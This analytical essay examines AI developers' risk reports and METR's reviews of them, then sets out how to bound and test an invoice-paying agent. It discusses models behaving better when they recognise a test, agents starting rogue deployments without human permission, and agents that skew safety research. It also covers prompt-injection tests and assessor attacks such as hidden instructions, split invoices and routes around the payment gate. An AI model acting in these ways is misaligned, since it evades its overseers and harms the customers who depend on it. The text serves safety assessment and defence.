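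Even a fixed threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the developer and its outside reviewer can disagree about whether a condition has occurred, the developer should state in its safety claim who decides.

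### What METR's reviews could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims five times since October 2025. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, but its reasons differed from Anthropic's several times.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and Anthropic's alignment checks had missed some misbehaviour. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Assessors don't have that kind of evidence for a model that is about to be released, or for an internal one such as Model 2.

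METR was more critical of the February section on automated research. Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 17% of all staff might have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had in the meantime reported the model automating a whole field of research.

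In that review, METR also questioned the report's scope. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of the research itself. Even if Opus 4.6 cannot replace researchers, that does not rule out this danger.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasoning supports a claim of low risk for a much shorter time than the rating suggests, because it stops applying once a sufficiently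 stronger model arrives.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence, but had little chance of finding a deployment or an incident that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

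METR had much better access for its November work, which included its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot see, whereas the October review showed them its full reasoning about limited material.

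METR's decision about Opus 4.1 in the pilot remains the clearest test of scope. Reviewers could repeat the test each time by asking for a list of every model and group of users, then checking whether the argument applies to each one.

### METR's own limits

METR limited the scope of its own Frontier Risk Report too. The report examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

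That conclusion applies to four weeks in early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR also excluded a threat it called indirect undermining of human control, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the document. The finding about rogue deployments therefore does not cover, for example, an agent that skews safety research results while running where its developer deployed it.

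The four companies could not veto the report, but each could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and left because it disliked the findings. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering statements that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. METR disclosed all this, so readers can take it into account, and it wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure rules.

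METR's report assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for public releases. This design has an advantage over most reviews because it can cover models that a company never releases, although a stronger model may still appear the day after the assessment window closes.

### When the strongest model is outside the claim

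Limits of this kind are mostly to a developer's credit, because they make it possible to test a claim that would be untestable if it were simply "Claude is safe". A rating for named models on 15 July can turn out to be wrong. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* welcomed the pilot as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Mowshowitz was sceptical of regular risk reports at first, but now credits Anthropic with volunteering much new information, including some alarming details.

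Cotra (2026), however, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims are still too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She worked on one of METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. She would prefer companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. Stating the date and models that a claim covers makes it easier to understand, but by her standard "low" risk is still too vague to check.

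A developer could also abuse the choice of coverage date. If it expects bad results from a new model, it could set the date just before the model arrives, which would exclude the model without making any statement in the report false. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and its inclusion of Model 2 suggests that it didn't. But a reader who has only the report can't tell whether a date was chosen to leave a model out. A developer could remove this doubt by fixing its dates in advance and updating the report whenever staff begin to use a substantially stronger model.

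Until such an update appears, readers should apply the restrictive default and treat any model that a report does not cover as unrated. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each release, describing the model's tests and behaviour. This provides some of the missing information, but the February report says it goes further than system cards by also assessing the company's protections. A customer choosing Opus 5 in August could have read about its abilities in the system card, but could not have relied on the "low" ratings in a report about the models of 15 July.

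## Setting and judging the envelope of an AI agent

A company-wide risk report covers the worst a model might do across many uses. A customer who wants an agent to pay invoices needs an envelope for that one job, which is much narrower.

### An ODD for AI systems

In 2023, before agents were in wide use, Khlaaf proposed giving AI systems an operational design domain like that of a self-driving car. She objected that most audits examined a system's general properties without asking where people would use it. Her version of the ODD has five categories:

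- the application, such as law or human health;
- the people involved, from end users to the workers who label training data;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability;
- assets, such as money, data and computing power.

An assessor works through combinations of factors and writes down the hazards. For example, combining health, end users, training data and race leads the assessor to the hazard of a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data represented those patients badly.

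In response to the objection that a general-purpose model has no bounded domain, Khlaaf argues that nobody has to evaluate such a model on every conceivable task before assessing it for one. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every use.

*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) similarly bounds an agent by its workplace: the documents it uses, the tools it acts through and the checks its work must pass. The same model can then have a tight envelope in an accounts office but no envelope when used as a public chat assistant.

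This answer works for a company that builds an agent for one job. It helps the developer of a public assistant much less because, unlike an airliner's passengers, the assistant's users can change what it is used for. A user can switch from recipes to drug doses in one sentence.

Khlaaf's categories are better for finding hazards than for setting limits. A category like "finance" is too broad for software to check whether the system stays within it, and no category covers what the system may do, how much it may spend or how long it may run. She leaves the likelihood of each hazard to other research, so her method cannot provide the hazard rate for a safety claim.

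### What each layer of checks assumes

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make the ODD part of a chain of guarantees. Each layer of checks provides a guarantee that depends on an assumption, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care-home robot that a language model directs to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it.

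| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan follows the request, the rules and ethical limits |
| Operational | The plan passed the user layer | The robot acts only inside its ODD, with less freedom when conditions get worse |
| Functional | The robot is inside its ODD | No collisions, limited force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation |

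If staff are performing a clinical procedure in Room 15, the operational layer cancels the robot's visit. It also sets what the paper calls an autonomy envelope, which consists of the robot's level of independence, the tools it may use and how long it may act before a checkpoint.

Leaving the ODD voids every guarantee further down the chain, even if the robot can physically continue. The same would apply to the invoice agent if the customer's ledger went offline. The agent could still send payments, but nobody could guarantee that it would pay each invoice only once.

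Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check can never be enough because the necessary information arrives at different times. The rules are known in advance, but the robot can observe the state of the room only when it arrives, and can detect a resident stepping into its path only while it is moving. This is a good argument for checking at several points. The claim that at least three layers are needed is less secure outside robotics, and the position paper reports no experiment. A payment agent has no arm to control, though it still has a final stage, because only the bank can confirm that a payment went through.

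If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the simplest bound on the whole system is:

> Probability that all three hold ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each layer works 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, which would allow up to 180 failures in 6,000 invoices. The bound holds even if the layers tend to fail together, as they may if they all rely on the same language model.

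The developer has to re-estimate these probabilities whenever it changes the model. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet has a satisfactory way to estimate them, because each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones and standard statistical methods assume independent cases. Their framework also doesn't measure usefulness, since a layer that blocked every action would still meet its guarantee.

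They would like guarantees to weaken gradually when an assumption is slightly wrong, instead of lapsing altogether. This requires a measure of how far the system has departed from the assumption. Differences in amount can serve as that measure for invoices, since one for €5,010 is probably much like one for €4,990, but small changes in wording can't do the same for instructions in ordinary language, because adding "not" can reverse their meaning.

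### Rules that the model cannot override

Many of an agent's limits do not need a probability. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied "symbolic guardrails", ordinary program code that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model decides. For instance, an airline's booking software can block the cancellation of a flight that has already departed.

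They first reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Some of these gave only instructions such as refusing anything "unsafe", and most gave none. Five of the 25 tests for field-specific agents set checkable rules for the agent as a whole, but none of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents did. This supports Khlaaf's view that the agent's job has to be defined first.

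The researchers then examined the rules for three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking the values in a request or making the user confirm it.

Finally, they ran the agents with and without this code. The agents had the full rules in their prompts both times.

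| Agent | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Tasks completed, without guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, it broke a rule in 62% of tasks. With guardrails, the violations had to fall to zero, because the researchers counted only violations their code could block.

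More surprisingly, the agents completed more tasks with guardrails, although the gains for the airline agent could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that when the code blocks an action, the agent learns from the error message what was wrong and can then try something permitted.

The 74% figure may not carry over to other businesses. Language models wrote the rules for the medical agent, and the researchers left out ten enforceable ones that needed a medical expert. They also found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce:

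- using the right tone;
- not inventing facts;
- following a procedure in a conversation;
- applying common sense, for example in judging whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

A developer can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one. For example, the airline could block compensation until the customer types exactly that word. This rule is enforceable, but it will annoy customers who ask for "money back" instead.

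Code can also enforce a wrong rule without error. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An assessor therefore has to test the rules as well as the model.

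### The attributes of an agent's envelope

An agent's envelope needs limits on nine attributes. Software can enforce part of each one:

| Attribute | What software can enforce | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which kinds of case reach the agent | Whether an odd request is part of the job |
| Tools and permissions | Which tools it can call, and with what values | Whether a permitted call is sensible |
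| Data sources | Which files and websites it can open | Whether their contents are true |
| Counterparties | Which accounts and addresses it can deal with | Whether an approved party is acting honestly |
| Spending | Limits per action, per party and per day | Whether a purchase is worth the money |
| Task length | The maximum number of steps and minutes | Whether the work is going well enough to continue |
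| Reversibility | A delay or block on listed actions | Whether an unlisted action can be undone |
| Supervision | A wait until a person approves | How carefully that person looked |
| Model version | A refusal to run an untested version | Whether a small change needs a full retest |

A person makes the judgement about supervision, and the developer makes the one about versions. The model makes most of the others, so the developer has to measure how often the model gets them wrong, including by running the tests of off-topic requests.

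Payment companies have begun to standardise some of these limits. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch of AP2, a standard for purchases by agents. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a user who will not be present for a purchase signs a "mandate" that sets constraints on it. The merchant and the payment provider must check those constraints with ordinary code, never with a language model. The standard recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

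Compared with the list, AP2 covers counterparties, spending authority and evidence for disputes well. It does not limit what the agent reads before buying or which model the agent runs on, and it does not cover one shopping agent passing its authority to another. It also leaves the choice of constraints to the user. A sample mandate from an earlier version of AP2 is for "cool red shoes in my size" and requires a refundable purchase, but the fields for merchants and product codes are empty. Software could check the refund terms and the deadline, but the model would decide which shoes are cool.

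The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers more of the list. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools, independence and area of impact, to require approval for irreversible actions such as payments, and to prefer fixed rules to instructions in a prompt. If the person who should approve an action is unreachable, the system should refuse it. The framework is voluntary guidance, so each company sets its own numerical limits.

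One of its case studies shows how a company might choose them. Dayos, a software firm, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of the requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and does not work on the remaining 10%. The study reports annual savings of $121,000 but no error rate, so readers cannot tell whether 60% was the right share.

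The firm also counts access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to a file, revoking that access an hour later does not erase any copies that person made. A developer should call an action reversible only if someone can undo its consequences as well as the action itself.

American standards work is at an earlier stage. In February, the standards agency NIST launched a programme on the interoperability, identity and security of agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). These topics mainly concern permissions and counterparties.

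### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Agents are easier to confine than cars in one respect, because software can enforce some of their limits. For example, a payment system can refuse every invoice over €5,000, whereas a car has no way to prevent a sudden downpour. In four other respects, an agent's envelope needs more than an ODD does.

An agent alters the records that define its own envelope, whereas a car doesn't change the weather it drives through. An invoice currently counts as routine only if the customer has paid at least three of that supplier's invoices in the past year. After a year of automation, the agent itself may have made all three payments. If the supplier is a fraudster, each payment helps its next invoice count as routine. The envelope should therefore rely on records that the agent cannot create or edit, such as approvals by clerks.

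The text an agent reads also differs from the rain a car drives through, because people sometimes write it to mislead the agent. IMDA describes tests by Google and Singaporean agencies in which a malicious chatbot told an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. The envelope has to list the sources an agent may read and state that nothing in them can extend the agent's permissions. It also needs a separate claim about attacks. An error rate measured on randomly chosen invoices is little help in predicting the error rate on forged ones, because a forger will keep sending whichever kind works.

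Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. A supplier can split a €9,000 bill into two invoices for €4,500, and each will pass a €5,000 limit. The error messages helped Hong and colleagues' agents find a safe alternative, but they could also lead an agent to split a payment itself. The envelope therefore needs limits on totals and a ban on risky combinations, such as reading bank details and sending email. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements in that study involved the order of actions or the flow of information. This may mean that such rules are rarely needed, or that people who write rules one sentence at a time overlook combinations.

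Developers update agents often. Tuan and Sanyal tie their proposed safety certificate to a specific version of the agent. The invoice agent's version number already has to cover its model, prompt and tools, and it should also cover the checking software. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as "prompt refinements". That is risky as a general rule, because the off-topic tests showed that a prompt's wording can strongly affect what a model refuses.

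### The finished invoice envelope

The developer of the invoice agent can now complete its document. The developer puts a payment gate, which is ordinary software, between the agent and the bank. The agent matches invoice lines to the order, chooses the ledger accounts and requests payment, and the gate checks the conditions. The example and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Limit or figure |
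|---|---|
| Claim | The agent records or pays an accepted invoice wrongly in at most 0.8% of cases, with 95% confidence |
| Attacks | The claim does not cover deliberate fraud; the spending limits cap the loss |
| Version | September release, with version numbers for the model, prompt, tools and gate |
| Invoice | Electronic with separate data fields, in euros, at most 40 lines, with a number that the supplier has not used before |
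| Supplier | On the approved list; clerks have approved at least three of its invoices, including one in the past 12 months |
| Bank account | Matches the supplier's record |
| Purchase order | Open, with the invoice total within 2% of the amount outstanding |
| Spending | €5,000 per invoice, €10,000 per supplier per week and €250,000 per day |
| Changed bank details | €1,000 per invoice for at least 90 days, and until a clerk has confirmed the change by phoning the supplier |
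| Tools | Read orders and supplier records, write ledger entries, request payments; no email, web access or editing of supplier records |
| Task length | 20 tool calls or five minutes |
| Expected coverage | 60%, or 6,000 of 10,000 invoices a month |
| Gate errors | Refuses about 3% of invoices that meet the conditions; lets through at most 0.5% of test invoices altered to break one |
| Fallback | A clerk takes over the same day; if more than 600 invoices are waiting, the customer brings in temporary staff |
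| Exit log | The reason for each refusal, the time, who took over and how the case ended, with monthly totals by type of supplier |
| Widening | One kind of invoice at a time, after a fresh test and with the customer's written approval |
| Withdrawal | Any payment to an account not on record, five errors in a weekly sample of 200, or any untested change of version |

The gate treats anything it cannot check as outside the envelope. Most of its mistaken refusals happen when the order system is offline or two records spell a supplier's name differently.

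The 0.8% comes from a random sample of 2,000 invoices that the gate had accepted. The agent made eight errors, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.72%, and the developer rounded this up. Because the test covered the gate and the agent together, the figure includes errors on invoices that the gate should have refused. The gate's 0.5% comes from a test on 600 altered invoices, all of which it refused.

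None of the 2,000 payments went to the wrong account, but that only rules out an error rate above 0.15%, or nine misdirected payments a month. To show that fewer than one payment in 10,000 is misdirected, the developer would need about 30,000 payments with no such error, which would take five months. Testing alone therefore cannot establish that the worst errors are rare enough, so the customer has to rely on the gate's account check and the spending limits.

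A payment can also fail halfway, for instance if the connection drops after the agent has sent it but before the bank replies. Trying again might pay the supplier twice, while giving up might leave a payment out of the ledger. The gate handles this in four steps:

1. It locks the purchase order and creates a unique payment reference.
2. It sends the payment once, with that reference.
3. When the bank confirms the payment, the gate records it and releases the lock.
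4. If the bank does not reply, the gate asks what happened to that reference. It sends the payment again only if the bank confirms that it rejected the first one. After an hour without an answer, a clerk takes over and the lock stays on.

AP2 similarly bars shopping agents from presenting a second open mandate until they have received a rejection receipt for the first. Neither system treats a lack of response as a rejection.

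The condition about clerks' approvals adds work, because a clerk must look at every active supplier at least once a year. Clerks can do much of this through the weekly sample.

That sample is good at catching sudden failures. If the agent keeps its measured error rate of 0.4%, five errors in 200 would occur by chance less than once in ten years. If the rate jumped to 3%, the rule would have about a 70% chance of stopping the agent each week. If it rose to 1%, which is already above the claimed limit, that chance would be only about 5%. The developer should therefore also combine the samples every three months and recalculate the upper limit.

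To widen the envelope, the developer follows the procedure described earlier, in which the agent works alongside the clerks before it takes over a new kind of invoice.

### How an assessor would try to break it

An assessor can start with tests just above and below each numerical threshold, as Tuan and Sanyal do. Here that means invoices for €5,000.00 and €5,000.01, with 40 and 41 lines, and on the 90th and 91st day after a change of bank details. Their broader method, which derives tests from a structured description of an industry's rules, produced tests for only 48% of the regulatory requirements they had listed, so an assessor should not rely on generated tests alone.

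Supplier names and invoice numbers are easier to exploit. The Vietnamese bank's error suggests trying suppliers whose names differ only by an accent. The assessor can also resubmit invoice "0147" as "147", which a poorly designed check would treat as a new number. If the customer has already paid the first copy, the purchase order has no balance outstanding, so the gate blocks the duplicate. The assessor should therefore send both copies within the same second, to test whether the lock works before the ledger records the first payment.

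Other attacks target the agent:

- Hide an instruction in a line description, such as a request to book the cost to another department. The gate controls the payee and the amount, so the assessor should look for changes in the ledger entries.
- Send three invoices for €4,900 from one supplier in a week, each with its own purchase order. The gate should stop the third.
- Cut the connection at every stage of a payment, then count the payments in the bank's records instead of the agent's.
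- Change one sentence of the prompt and check that the gate refuses to work until someone has tested the new version.
- Look for a way around the gate. If the agent's password also works on the bank's website, none of the limits on payments are enforced.

The assessor should also count the refusals in the exit log. If 10,000 invoices arrived and the gate accepted 6,000, the log should contain 4,000 refusals. If any are missing, somebody may have processed those cases by hand to make the figures look better.

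The fraudster from the earlier example, who changed a supplier's bank details four months ago, now has to get past a phone call. The call is a safeguard only if the clerk dials a number already on file rather than the one on the forged letter. If the clerk is fooled, the fraudster can take up to €10,000 a week, provided there are enough open orders to bill against.

A careful assessor would find a larger gap, which is that no condition requires the goods to have arrived. An approved supplier could send a correct invoice for an open order, be paid and deliver nothing. The developer can close this gap by requiring a warehouse record of the delivery, which software can check. But services such as cleaning and repairs often have no such record. If 900 of the 6,000 accepted invoices lack one, coverage falls from 60% to 51%, and the developer has to measure the error rate again on the remaining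 invoices.
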